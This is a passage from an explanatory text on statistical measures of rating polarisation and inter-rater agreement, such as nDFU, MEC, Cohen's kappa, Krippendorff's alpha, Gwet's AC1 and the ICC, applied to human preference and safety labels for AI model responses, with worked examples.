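The normalised distance from unimodality (nDFU) avoids the problem with skew. To compute it, we take the height of each bar in the histogram except the tallest and subtract the height of its neighbour on the side facing the tallest bar. If the histogram has a single peak, no difference is positive, because the bars never get taller as we move away from the peak. The score is the largest difference divided by the height of the tallest bar, or 0 if no difference is positive. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos,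 2026) uses nDFU to study whether demographic groups account for polarised ratings. It cites earlier work, co-written by Pavlopoulos, in which nDFU matched human judgements of disagreement better than established agreement measures did.

The skewed ratings in the last example score 0 on nDFU, as do H1 and H2. H5 scores 0.17, because its second peak is a sixth as tall as its first. H3 and H4 both score 1, since each has two equal peaks with nothing between them. But if everyone in H4 who answered 5 had answered 4 instead, the two bars would be adjacent and the score would drop to 0.

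Ignoring distance is a fault for some purposes but not others. Musco and colleagues defend it by arguing that groups exist when people differ more between groups than within them, regardless of the absolute size of the differences. This approach works well for finding items that raters may have read in two ways, since two readings can produce ratings of 3 and 5 as easily as 1 and 7. It works much less well for finding strong conflict.

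### The effort needed to reach consensus

A more recent proposal defines polarisation as resistance to agreement. In *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026) measure it as the smallest total distance people would have to move to end up at the same point. In H3 this is 42 scale points, because either seven people must cross the whole scale or everyone must cover part of it. It is 24 for H2, 14 for H4 and 12 for H5, where only the two dissenters need to move.

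In this simple form the measure is again one of spread, the total distance from the median, and it fails Esteban and Ray's requirement about merging groups. Aranda and colleagues therefore add two exponents:

$$MEC_{\alpha,\beta} = \min_y \sum_i p_i^{\,\alpha}\, |x_i - y|^{\beta}.$$

An α above 1 gives large groups more than proportional weight, which the merging requirement provably needs. A β above 1 penalises one long move more than several short moves of the same total length, on the assumption that people resist large changes of mind. β also affects which consensus has the lowest total penalty. With 49 people at one extreme and 52 at the other, a β of 1 puts that consensus at the majority's position, so the minority has to move all the way. With α and β both at 2, it lies just on the majority's side of the midpoint.

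Here too, the weight on group size has the odd consequence that the score can fall while some raters' views are hardening. Suppose a scale runs from 0 to 1, and 40 people are moderately opposed to something (0.25) while 60 are moderately in favour (0.75). With both exponents at 2, the score falls if one of the 60 moves to 1, and it does not rise above its original value until about 17 have moved. This is because the first few leave a large group and are too few to count for much in their new position. Aranda and colleagues argue that identification with a group should work this way.

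### The five groups compared

In the table, 0 means no polarisation and 1 is the score of H3. Van der Eijk's coefficient *A* is converted to (1 − *A*)/2, following Di Martino and colleagues, and the other scores are rescaled where necessary. The exponents 2 and 1.15 are the ones Aranda and colleagues recommend.

| Measure | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | H5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
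| Van der Eijk, (1 − *A*)/2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 0.8 | 0 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 1.6 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Bimodality coefficient | undefined | 0.57 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| nDFU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| MEC, exponents 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| MEC, exponents 2 and 1.15 | 0 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

Every measure gives H3 the top score, though two of them give H4 the same score and one also gives it to H5. The measures differ most on H5, the 12–2 split. The Esteban–Ray index ranks it as the second most polarised group because its two camps are as far apart as the scale allows. MEC with the recommended exponents ranks it as the least polarised after H1 because squaring the group sizes gives the minority only a thirty-sixth of the majority's weight.

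Most of these scores become useless once developers reduce graded comparisons to A-or-B labels. With only two possible answers, van der Eijk's formula divides by zero. nDFU is always 0 because the histogram's two bars are adjacent, and the bimodality coefficient is always 1 unless the raters are unanimous. The Esteban–Ray index and MEC still work, but they depend only on the size of the majority. Finding polarised items in preference data therefore requires the original graded answers.

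### Testing the scores against experts

Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima tried to determine which score is best by asking experts. They invited 294 researchers who had published on polarisation, and 60 took part, 47 of them political scientists. Each expert saw fifteen histograms of opinions measured on a five-point scale, and rated how polarised each one was from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). The researchers dropped two experts who seemed to have misunderstood the task. One had rated every histogram between 0 and 4, and the other's ratings ran opposite to nearly everyone else's.

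They then fitted a new index to the average scores. It counts pairs of people whose opinions lie on opposite sides of neutral, giving more weight to pairs that are further apart. Pairs on the same side add nothing to the score, and when the researchers allowed these pairs a positive weight, the best-fitting weight was still zero. Aranda and colleagues object that a group with 10% neutral, 40% agreeing and 50% strongly agreeing therefore scores 0 although it has not reached consensus. This objection is strong if polarisation means resistance to consensus, but much weaker if it means division into opposing sides.

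The new index typically differed from the experts' average score by 7.6 points out of 100. Since the researchers had fitted it to the same fifteen histograms, they also predicted the score for each histogram using a fit to the other fourteen, and the typical error rose to 9.6. Van der Eijk's coefficient, which they had not fitted to any data, had a typical error of 11.4, so the new index's advantage is fairly small. The standard deviation, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, had a typical error of 27.9, mainly because it was too high for histograms that the experts scored low.

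The same comparison is unfair to the Esteban–Ray index because the researchers did not rescale it to run from 0 to 100. Its typical error was 96 points with α at 0, 14.8 at 0.8, 14.3 at 1 and 25.9 at 1.6. With α at 0, its values for the fifteen histograms ranged from 61 to 190, so its error would have been large even if it had ranked them all correctly.

Aranda and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only the order of the histograms. They use Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs that a measure orders as the experts do minus the share it orders the opposite way. Fifteen histograms form 105 pairs, so one can estimate the number of reversed pairs from each value of τ.

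| Measure | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| MEC, exponents 2 and 1.15 | 0.89 | 6 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 0.8 | 0.89 | 6 |
| MEC, exponents 1 and 1 | 0.77 | 12 |
| Van der Eijk | 0.67 | 17 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 1.6 | 0.52 | 25 |

MEC's result should be given less weight because Aranda and colleagues were testing their own measure, and they chose its exponents by searching for the values that best matched these same expert rankings. Unlike Koudenburg and colleagues, they did not then check their index on other histograms. Even with this advantage, MEC only tied with the Esteban–Ray index, which dates from 1994. The exponent also matters more than the choice of formula, since the Esteban–Ray index is joint first with one value of α and last with another. The simple form of MEC, which measures spread, matched the expert rankings better than van der Eijk's coefficient,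 which was designed to detect departures from a single peak.

We can't determine how to score H5 from the fifteen histograms. The two measures that tied for first place give it 0.47 and 0.09, so they must differ on cases that the benchmark barely covers. Only one of the histograms was meant to have a majority at a single point, as H5 does, and a plotting error changed what the experts saw. The survey's charts cut bars off at 44%, so the majority's bar appeared at 44% instead of 80%. The error also affected three other histograms, but their peaks should have been only 45%.

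The instructions also partly defined polarisation for the experts. Koudenburg and colleagues told them to judge how divided the opinions were, and showed them an even split between the extremes as an example of a score of 100. The results therefore show how specialists apply that definition, but not whether it is the right one for ratings of model responses.

The choice of score may matter little for many items. In *A Polarized Discourse*, participants guessed how ten Australians would answer a question, and the expert-based index of those guesses had a correlation of about 0.88 with the standard deviation of those guesses. A developer looking for camps could use the standard deviation to find the items with the most spread, then look at their histograms. This would miss camps that sit close together, like H4's, because they have little spread and only a measure of shape such as nDFU will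 find them.

### Clusters of ratings and clusters of raters

A histogram shows the ratings for one item, so it can't show whether the same raters take the same side across items. In *Mixture polarization in inter-rater agreement analysis*, Mignemi, Calcagnì and colleagues (2023) look for groups of raters who differ consistently across items. Their main example is teachers who mark essays. A large variance between teachers could mean there are two groups of teachers, one strict and one generous, or a single group whose marks vary a lot.

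Mignemi and colleagues model each mark as the sum of the effects of the essay's recorded features, the teacher's personal tendency and random noise. In standard models, these tendencies follow a single bell curve, which rules out separate camps of teachers. They instead allow any number of clusters and estimate the number from the data, using a Dirichlet process mixture. Their index, λ, measures how polarised the resulting distribution of tendencies is.

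This approach needs many ratings from each rater. In the main version of the model, each essay has only one marker, so a teacher who happens to receive better essays may look generous unless the recorded features explain the difference. A group of strict raters may not distort preference data, because strict and generous raters can still prefer the same responses.

### Items with three to five raters

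The examples so far have fourteen raters, but Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos report that many language datasets have only three to five per item. They say that nDFU is undefined for two raters and of marginal use for three. With three raters, it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it is 1 whenever the ratings are all different and skip at least one point on the scale between them. Ratings of 3, 5 and 6 therefore get the same score as H3.

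Such false alarms would be common. For example, a population has a single peak if a quarter of people answer 4 and the shares fall steadily to one in sixteen at each end of the scale. If three random people from this population rated each item, 41% of items would have an nDFU of 1.

Small groups inflate Group Internal Agreement, and they also hide real polarisation. If the population's split is like H5's, a group of five raters will include no one from the minority on 46% of items. Van der Eijk's coefficient is −1 for a population split evenly between 1 and 7, but it averages exactly 0 across groups of three, which is also the score for ratings spread evenly across the scale. The average is −0.25 for groups of five and only −0.65 for groups of twenty, because small samples rarely split evenly and any imbalance raises the score.

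Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that about twenty raters per item are enough, since adding more does little to make polarisation estimates more consistent. Their evidence for larger groups comes from two related datasets of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, the only ones they know of with so many raters per item. Repeated samples of twenty can also give consistent scores that are all too low, and averaging over many items does not remove this bias. To compare how polarised two datasets are, a developer should therefore draw the same number of ratings at random from every item in both.

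## Agreement beyond chance across a whole dataset

Three to five raters are too few to score a single item well, but a dataset may hold thousands of items, and pooling them makes it possible to compare ratings across items. If raters respond to what they are judging, two ratings of the same item should match more often than two ratings of different items. Most standard coefficients measure how much more often, so they take their baseline from the data, unlike r_wg, whose baseline is an assumption about how random answers would spread.

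### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two people label 100 model responses as safe or unsafe without reading them, and each marks a random 95 as safe. They will agree on 90.5 responses on average, nearly always because both said "safe". If each had marked a random half as safe, they would agree on 50 on average. If they instead spread random ratings evenly over a seven-point scale, they would agree on about 14. Raw agreement of 90% can therefore reflect either careful labeling or chance, depending on how many answers are available and how common each one is.

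The bottom of the scale is no more informative. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, point out that raters who work independently will almost never disagree on every item, so 0% does not mark the absence of reliability, and only 100% has a clear meaning.

### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, compares two raters who put the same items into categories. Write *p*ₒ for the share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ for the share on which they would agree by chance. Then

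$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{Ak}\, p_{Bk},$$

where *p*ₐₖ and *p*ᵦₖ are the shares of items that raters A and B put in category *k*. The numerator is the agreement above chance, and the denominator is the most that it could have been. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative below it.

*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) gives a medical example. A neurologist in New Orleans and another in Winnipeg reviewed the records of the same 69 patients and judged how likely each was to have multiple sclerosis. The rows show the New Orleans neurologist's diagnoses and the columns show the Winnipeg neurologist's.

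| | Certain | Probable | Possible | Doubtful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Probable | 3 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| Possible | 2 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 22 |
| Doubtful | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 21 |
| Total | 11 | 29 | 11 | 18 | 69 |

The two agreed on 33 of the 69 patients (48%), those along the diagonal. To find the chance level, we multiply the row total for each category by its column total, add up the four products and divide by 69². This gives 26%, so kappa is (0.48 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.26), or 0.30.

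William Scott's pi, from 1955, differs from kappa only in its baseline. It averages the two raters' shares for each category and squares the result. This assumes that both raters draw on one common distribution, so pi and kappa differ when the raters use the categories at different rates. In a separate series of 149 Winnipeg patients, the local neurologist diagnosed 84 as certain cases and the New Orleans neurologist diagnosed only 44. Kappa is 0.21 for these patients and pi is 0.18.

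Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa because, when one rater is systematically more willing than the other to use a category, the chance level falls and kappa rises, even though the difference is itself evidence of unreliability. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, see an advantage in calculating chance agreement from separate distributions when the two groups being compared are different populations of raters, who may well use the categories in different proportions. Within one crowdsourced dataset, they treat raters as interchangeable because each contributes only a small number of labels. A pooled baseline suits most preference data because there, too, each rater contributes few labels.

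### Weighted kappa for ordered answers

Ordinary kappa gives no credit for near misses. A patient whom one neurologist called certain and the other probable counts against it as much as one whom they called certain and doubtful. Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, attaches a penalty to each kind of disagreement:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average penalty observed}}{\text{average penalty expected by chance}}.$$

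A common penalty is the square of the number of steps between the two answers. Of the 36 disagreements in the table, 31 were one step apart, four were two steps apart and one was three steps apart, so the penalties add up to 31 + 16 + 9 = 56. Chance would have produced about 150, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.63. If the penalty is instead the number of steps, weighted kappa is 0.48.

The same 69 pairs of diagnoses therefore yield 0.30, 0.48 or 0.63, depending on the penalties. These should reflect how much each disagreement matters to the people who will use the answers, so the data can't determine which value is right. Squared steps can be a poor choice for graded preference labels. On Anthropic's eight-point scale, answers of 1 and 4 become the same training label and answers of 4 and 5 become opposite ones, yet the penalty for the first pair is nine times as large. A developer who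 trains on A-or-B labels should measure agreement on those labels.

### Fleiss' kappa for many raters

Joseph Fleiss extended the method to more than two raters in 1971. His *p*ₒ is raw agreement over all pairs of raters. To get *p*ₑ, he pooled every rating in the dataset and added up the squared shares of the categories, which gives the chance that two ratings drawn at random (with replacement) would match. Because he pooled the ratings, his statistic generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, even though it is called Fleiss' kappa.

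The correction can matter a lot. Raw agreement was 71% on the four responses that Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev rated for helpfulness. But thirteen of their sixteen ratings were 6s, so two ratings drawn at random match 68% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa is only 0.09.

The formula allows different people to rate different items, but every item must have the same number of ratings. Many datasets do not meet that condition.

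### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, unequal numbers of ratings per item, and several kinds of scale. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement within items and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings had been dealt out to the items at random.

Suppose three raters each say which of two responses is better for six prompts, and Chloe skips the fourth.

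| Prompt | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | B |
| 4 | B | B | – |
| 5 | A | A | A |
| 6 | A | B | B |

We first count the labels that have another label in their row to compare with. All seventeen do, of which nine are A and eight are B.

Next we find the disagreement in each row. Prompt 3 has two As and one B. Comparing each label with the other two gives six comparisons, of which four are mismatches. We divide the mismatches by the number of other labels in the row, which is two, so the row contributes 2. This division gives each row a total weight equal to its number of labels. Prompt 6 also contributes 2, and the other rows contribute nothing. Observed disagreement is the sum of these contributions divided by the total number of labels, 4/17, or 0.235.

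The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the seventeen, without replacement, differ. This is 2 × 9 × 8/(17 × 16), or 0.529. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.235/0.529, or 0.56.

Prompt 4 still contributes two matching labels. Dropping it because it lacks a third label would give an alpha of 0.48. Alpha would have been 0.58 if Chloe had answered B and 0.36 if she had answered A, so one label can change the result by more than 0.2 in a table this small.

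On complete data with unordered categories, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. They differ only because alpha's baseline draws labels without replacement, which makes alpha slightly higher in small samples. For the five complete rows above, alpha is 0.48 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.44. With thousands of labels, the two are practically equal.

Alpha handles missing ratings safely only if the gaps are unrelated to what those ratings would have been. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, describe a dataset in which the two are related by design. Experts scored about 300 product ideas written by language models, but scored an idea's innovativeness only if they had already found it specific and technically valid enough. When two experts disagree about technical validity, one may leave innovativeness blank, so the idea has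 one fewer score to compare. Screening also removes many of the weakest ideas, on which experts might have agreed most easily. Both effects make alpha for the later questions hard to interpret.

Hirota and colleagues found alphas that were often near zero and sometimes negative. A negative alpha means that ratings of the same idea differed more than ratings drawn from the whole table. They also report that the experts agreed better on which ideas were above average, but their measure of overlap (the number of ideas both experts picked divided by the number either picked) doesn't correct for chance, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would score about 0.33.

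### How the choice of distance changes the verdict

For answers on a scale, alpha multiplies each mismatch, both observed and expected, by a squared distance. Krippendorff defines several. The nominal distance is 1 for any two different answers, which is what the worked example used. The interval distance is the difference between the two numbers, so its square makes a gap of three points count nine times as much as a gap of one. The ordinal distance depends on how many ratings lie between two answers:

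$$\delta_{ck} = \sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2},$$

where *n*_g is the number of times raters used point *g* and *c* is the lower of the two answers. Neighbouring points are far apart on this measure if raters used them often, and close together if they used them rarely.

Krippendorff's example, with four raters and twelve items, has an alpha of 0.743 with nominal distances, 0.815 with ordinal ones and 0.849 with interval ones. An analyst who requires an alpha of at least 0.8 would reject the data using nominal distances but accept them using either of the others.

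The gap can be much wider on a seven-point scale. Suppose two raters score ten responses for quality.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Alpha is 0.27 with nominal distances, 0.57 with ordinal ones and 0.95 with interval ones. The interval version is close to 1 because the raters never differ by more than one point, which is much less than the distance between the good responses and the two bad ones. The ordinal version is much lower because sixteen of the twenty ratings are 6s and 7s, which puts 6 and 7 far apart in rank.

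The high figure comes entirely from responses 9 and 10. On the other eight, the raters agree on four, and alpha is 0.06 whichever distance we use. These ratings would help a developer filter out terrible responses, but they would be nearly worthless for training a model to prefer the best of several good ones. The interval distance also assumes that the step from 6 to 7 means as much as the step from 1 to 2, which raters may not intend.

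All the distances give the same alpha for A-or-B labels, because there are only two possible answers. For graded comparisons, an analyst can define a distance that suits the intended use, such as 0 for two answers on the same side and 1 for answers on opposite sides. The *krippendorffsalpha* package for the statistical language R accepts custom distances like this.

### When one label is much more common

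Two pairs of raters each label 100 responses as safe or unsafe. In both cases they agree on 94.

| | Mostly safe responses | Evenly mixed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 92 | 47 |
| Both say unsafe | 2 | 47 |
| Only rater 1 says unsafe | 3 | 3 |
| Only rater 2 says unsafe | 3 | 3 |
| Raw agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Chance agreement under kappa | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.37** | **0.88** |
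| Chance agreement under AC1 | 0.095 | 0.50 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | **0.93** | **0.88** |

Kappa drops from 0.88 to 0.37 because raters who say "safe" 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of responses by chance, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, though Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha fall in the same way.

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives a starker case, in which two raters checked 125 people for a trait. Both recorded it as present in 118 people and disagreed about the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet considers this result absurd and proposed the coefficient AC1 to avoid it.

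Gwet objects that kappa's baseline treats every rating as a possible guess. He argues that raters are sure about most items and guess only on some, so they can agree by chance only on items where at least one of them guessed. If guesses are coin flips between two labels, the raters agree on those items half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of items that involve a guess.

Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the raters use the two labels. If *p* is the overall share of "safe" labels, he takes 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 for an even mix and near 0 when one label dominates. For two labels this gives

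$$AC_1 = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 2p(1-p).$$

Gwet tested the coefficients on simulated data in which 95% of people had the trait. Each simulated rater flipped a coin some of the time and was right the rest of the time. AC1 came within about 2% of the true reliability, while kappa was between 32% and 60% too low. But the simulation follows the assumptions behind AC1, so it can't test them. A real rater who is unsure may choose the more common label instead of flipping a coin.

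That possibility is the main argument against AC1. The two people who read nothing and each marked a random 95 responses as safe have an average kappa of about 0, as they should. But their expected agreement is 90.5%, which gives an AC1 of 0.90. AC1 is also high in Gwet's own example, at 0.94, although the two raters never agreed that the trait was absent. If the rare label were "unsafe" and the purpose were to find unsafe responses, those ratings would have failed.

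Another weakness is that Gwet's formula treats an even mix of labels as a sign of guessing, when the mix may be even because half the responses are unsafe. For the evenly mixed responses above, the formula implies that at least one rater guessed on every item, although the raters agreed on 94 of them.

There is also a substantial case against kappa, because it depends on how common each label is as well as on how accurate the raters are. Suppose two raters each label 97% of safe responses and 97% of unsafe responses correctly, and make their errors independently. Their raw agreement is 94% on any set of responses, but their kappa is 0.88 if half the responses are unsafe, 0.59 if 5% are and 0.23 if 1% are. A low kappa therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the raters are unskilled.

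Kappa does reflect how far we can trust the rare label. When half the responses are unsafe and one of these raters flags a response, the other flags it too 94% of the time. When only 1% are unsafe, this falls to 26%, because most flags are now mistakes on safe responses. The raters are as careful as before, but their labels are much worse at separating safe responses from unsafe ones. Kappa or alpha is therefore the better guide to whether a dataset's labels distinguish its items. AC1 is closer to measuring how often raters are right, if we already have reason to believe they were reading carefully.

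A developer can avoid relying on either coefficient alone by reporting agreement separately for each label. Among the mostly safe responses, when one rater says "safe" the other agrees 97% of the time, but when one says "unsafe" the other agrees only 40% of the time. Among the evenly mixed responses, both figures are 94%. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reports the plurality share alongside alpha in its analysis of safety ratings and describes it as less sensitive to imbalance. Here the plurality share would not reveal the low agreement on "unsafe", since it averages 0.97 for both sets of responses.

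With preference labels, the same judgements can give very different values of kappa depending on how they are recorded. Suppose two raters compare model X with model Y on 100 prompts. Both prefer X on 92, both prefer Y on two, and they disagree on six. If we record which model won, kappa is 0.37. But if the interface shows the two responses in random order and we record whether the left or the right one won, about half of the 94 shared choices will fall on each side, and kappa will be about 0.88.

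The raters' choices are the same under both codings, but the definition of chance changes. When labels are coded as left or right, chance means picking a side of the screen without reading. When they are coded as X or Y, chance includes a general leaning towards X, so raters get credit only for agreeing on which prompts are exceptions to that leaning. A reported kappa or alpha for preference labels is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also explains how the labels were coded.

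For more than two categories, AC1's chance agreement is the sum of *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) over all categories, divided by the number of categories minus one. AC1 therefore depends on how many categories the scale offers, even if nobody uses some of them. For the ten quality ratings above, AC1 is 0.44 on the seven-point scale but would be 0.36 if the scale had offered only the four points the raters used. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this kind of dependence a fault in any reliability measure.

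AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales by giving partial credit for near misses, as weighted kappa does. *Computing Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients (CAC)* (Gwet, 2019), the manual for an R package, includes several sets of weights. With squared-distance weights, AC2 for the same ten responses is 0.97, so, like interval alpha, it hides how little the raters agree about the good responses.

### Where the usual cut-offs come from

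Many researchers interpret kappa with six labels that Landis and Koch proposed. They called agreement poor if kappa is negative. From zero upwards the label changes every 0.2, so agreement is slight for a kappa of up to 0.2, fair up to 0.4, moderate up to 0.6, substantial up to 0.8 and almost perfect above that.

Landis and Koch wanted consistent names for describing their results. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their example of the two neurologists. They did not propose a minimum acceptable value, although Wong and colleagues report that journals typically expect at least 0.6 because of this table. Even in the neurologists example, the label depends on how kappa penalizes disagreements. Agreement on the New Orleans patients is fair with ordinary kappa, moderate with linear penalties and substantial with squared penalties.

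The stricter cut-offs come from Krippendorff. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta trace 0.8 to his 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media. Krippendorff observed that when researchers in that field correlated two hand-coded variables, the correlations tended to be insignificant if reliability was below 0.8. He allowed variables with reliability between 0.667 and 0.8 for tentative conclusions only. The 0.667 cut-off comes from working practice rather than a calculation.

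Krippendorff's reasoning applies to alpha, to correlations and to random disagreement. In the 1990s, computational linguists adopted his numbers for kappa and used them for a different purpose, training classifiers. Reidsma and Carletta tested whether the cut-off still made sense for that purpose. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, added errors to the labels like those human raters make, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items. They then measured its accuracy on the other 1,000 items, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones.

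When the errors were random, the network learned well even from labels with a very low kappa. Its true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy because some of its apparent mistakes were mistakes in the test labels. When the simulated raters instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and these errors were scored as correct when the test labels contained the same error. Measured accuracy then exceeded true accuracy when kappa was below about 0.55 if the features strongly predicted the correct label, and could do so even when kappa was above 0.8 if they predicted it only weakly.

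The type of disagreement can therefore matter more than the amount. Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether one rater's label predicts the other's. An association is a warning that the errors follow a pattern that a model could learn. Finding no association is weaker evidence, since the test can miss patterns, especially when few items have more than one label. The test is also uninformative when there are only two possible labels, because raters who disagree must have chosen opposite ones.

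Even if the type of disagreement were the same everywhere, a fixed cut-off would not transfer between tasks, because kappa changes with the number of categories as well as with the mix of items, as we have already seen. Suppose two raters each choose the correct category 85% of the time, the categories are equally common and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. Kappa is 0.49 with two categories, 0.66 with five and 0.69 with ten, so the raters would pass a threshold of 0.667 only on the task with ten categories.

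Wong and colleagues add that the cut-offs date from a time when two trained graduate students might label a balanced set of texts under detailed guidelines. Crowdsourced judgements of subjective questions rarely reach these cut-offs, and kappas for user preferences typically lie between 0.3 and 0.5. Wong and colleagues propose judging a dataset's reliability against a repetition of the same task, for example with raters from another country, instead of against a universal scale. This comparison keeps the items and categories the same, but it can't establish that the labels are reliable enough for the developer's intended use.

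### Confidence intervals by resampling items

A coefficient computed from a sample of items depends on which items were sampled, and the bootstrap estimates how much it would vary with other items. We draw 100 items at random with replacement from a dataset of 100, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each item keeps all its ratings. We compute the coefficient for this new dataset, repeat the process perhaps 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

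For the evenly mixed responses, this gives a 95% interval for kappa of about 0.78 to 0.96. For the mostly safe ones, the interval is about −0.04 to 0.74. This second interval is so wide because kappa depends heavily on the two responses that both raters called unsafe, and about 13% of the resampled datasets contain neither. A developer who needs a useful estimate for a rare label should therefore collect more items likely to have it, though this changes the mix of items and therefore kappa.

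AC1 has a much narrower interval for the mostly safe responses, from about 0.87 to 0.98. Gwet counts its small standard error as an advantage, but a small standard error only means that the result would be similar with other items, and a coefficient can be consistently too high.

Hayes and Krippendorff resample pairs of ratings instead of whole items. In their example, five people rated how competitive 40 newspaper articles made a political candidate look, with some ratings missing. Ordinal alpha was 0.76, and resampling the 239 pairs gave an interval of 0.71 to 0.81. Pairs from the same article are not independent, since one person's unusual rating affects every pair that includes it. Resampling them separately can therefore make the interval too narrow, so resampling whole items is safer. For the same reason, items that share a prompt or a conversation should be resampled together.

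Many researchers test only whether agreement is better than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff consider that question irrelevant, because agreement can be better than chance even when the data are far too unreliable to use. They recommend choosing the lowest acceptable alpha beforehand and estimating the probability that the true value is below it. For the newspaper articles, that probability was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for a minimum of 0.80.

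Bootstrapping over items and Gwet's formulas for the standard error both treat the raters as fixed, so neither accounts for uncertainty from the choice of raters. An interval based on five raters and 10,000 items may be extremely narrow, but it describes only how much those five people would agree on more items of the same kind. Five other raters might agree much more or much less.

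## How reliable an average of several raters is

Kappa and alpha measure how well one person's ratings can replace another's. Developers often average several ratings of each response, and the average can be reliable even if no single rater is. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the usual statistic for numerical ratings, has one version for a single rater's scores and another for a panel's average.

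### Splitting a rating into parts

Suppose three raters score four responses from 1 to 7.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Mean | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the standard model for such a table, which treats each rating as a sum:

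$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here μ is the overall mean, α*ᵢ* is how far response *i* lies above or below it, and β*ⱼ* is how generous rater *j* is. The residual, ε*ᵢⱼ*, includes both carelessness and any real liking that rater *j* has for response *i* in particular. With one rating per cell, we can't tell the two apart.

Next we estimate how much each part varies. If we subtract the row and column effects from every rating, the squares of what is left add up to 8. Dividing by (4 − 1)(3 − 1) gives a residual variance of 1.33. The four response means also have a variance of 1.33, but some of that is noise because each mean averages only three ratings. Subtracting a third of the residual variance leaves 0.89 for real differences between responses. Similarly, the rater means have a variance of 1, and subtracting a quarter of the residual variance leaves 0.67 for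 differences in generosity between raters.

### The versions of the intraclass correlation

Every version of the ICC is the share of variance that comes from the items. Write σ²_I, σ²_R and σ²_E for the item, rater and residual variances. For absolute agreement, differences in generosity count as error, so for an average of *k* raters

$$ICC_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2 + (\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2)/k}.$$

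For consistency, they do not count:

$$ICC_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_E^2/k}.$$

Setting *k* to 1 gives the single-rater versions. The twelve ratings above therefore have four different ICCs.

| | One rater | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Consistency | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Ben and Eva put four responses in the same order but always scored them one point apart, so their ratings have a consistency of 1 and an absolute agreement of 0.89. Consistency is enough if every rater scores every response, or if developers turn each person's ratings into preference labels, because a strict rater is then equally strict with everything being compared. If different people score different responses, a response can get a low score just because its rater was strict, so absolute agreement is the right version to use.

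In many crowdsourced datasets, each item has its own set of raters, so we can't separate raters' generosity from the residual. Analysts then use a simpler one-way ICC that counts both as error. Krippendorff's alpha with interval distances is close to the single-rater form of this ICC, so it measures the reliability of individual ratings, not of their average.

### The Spearman–Brown formula

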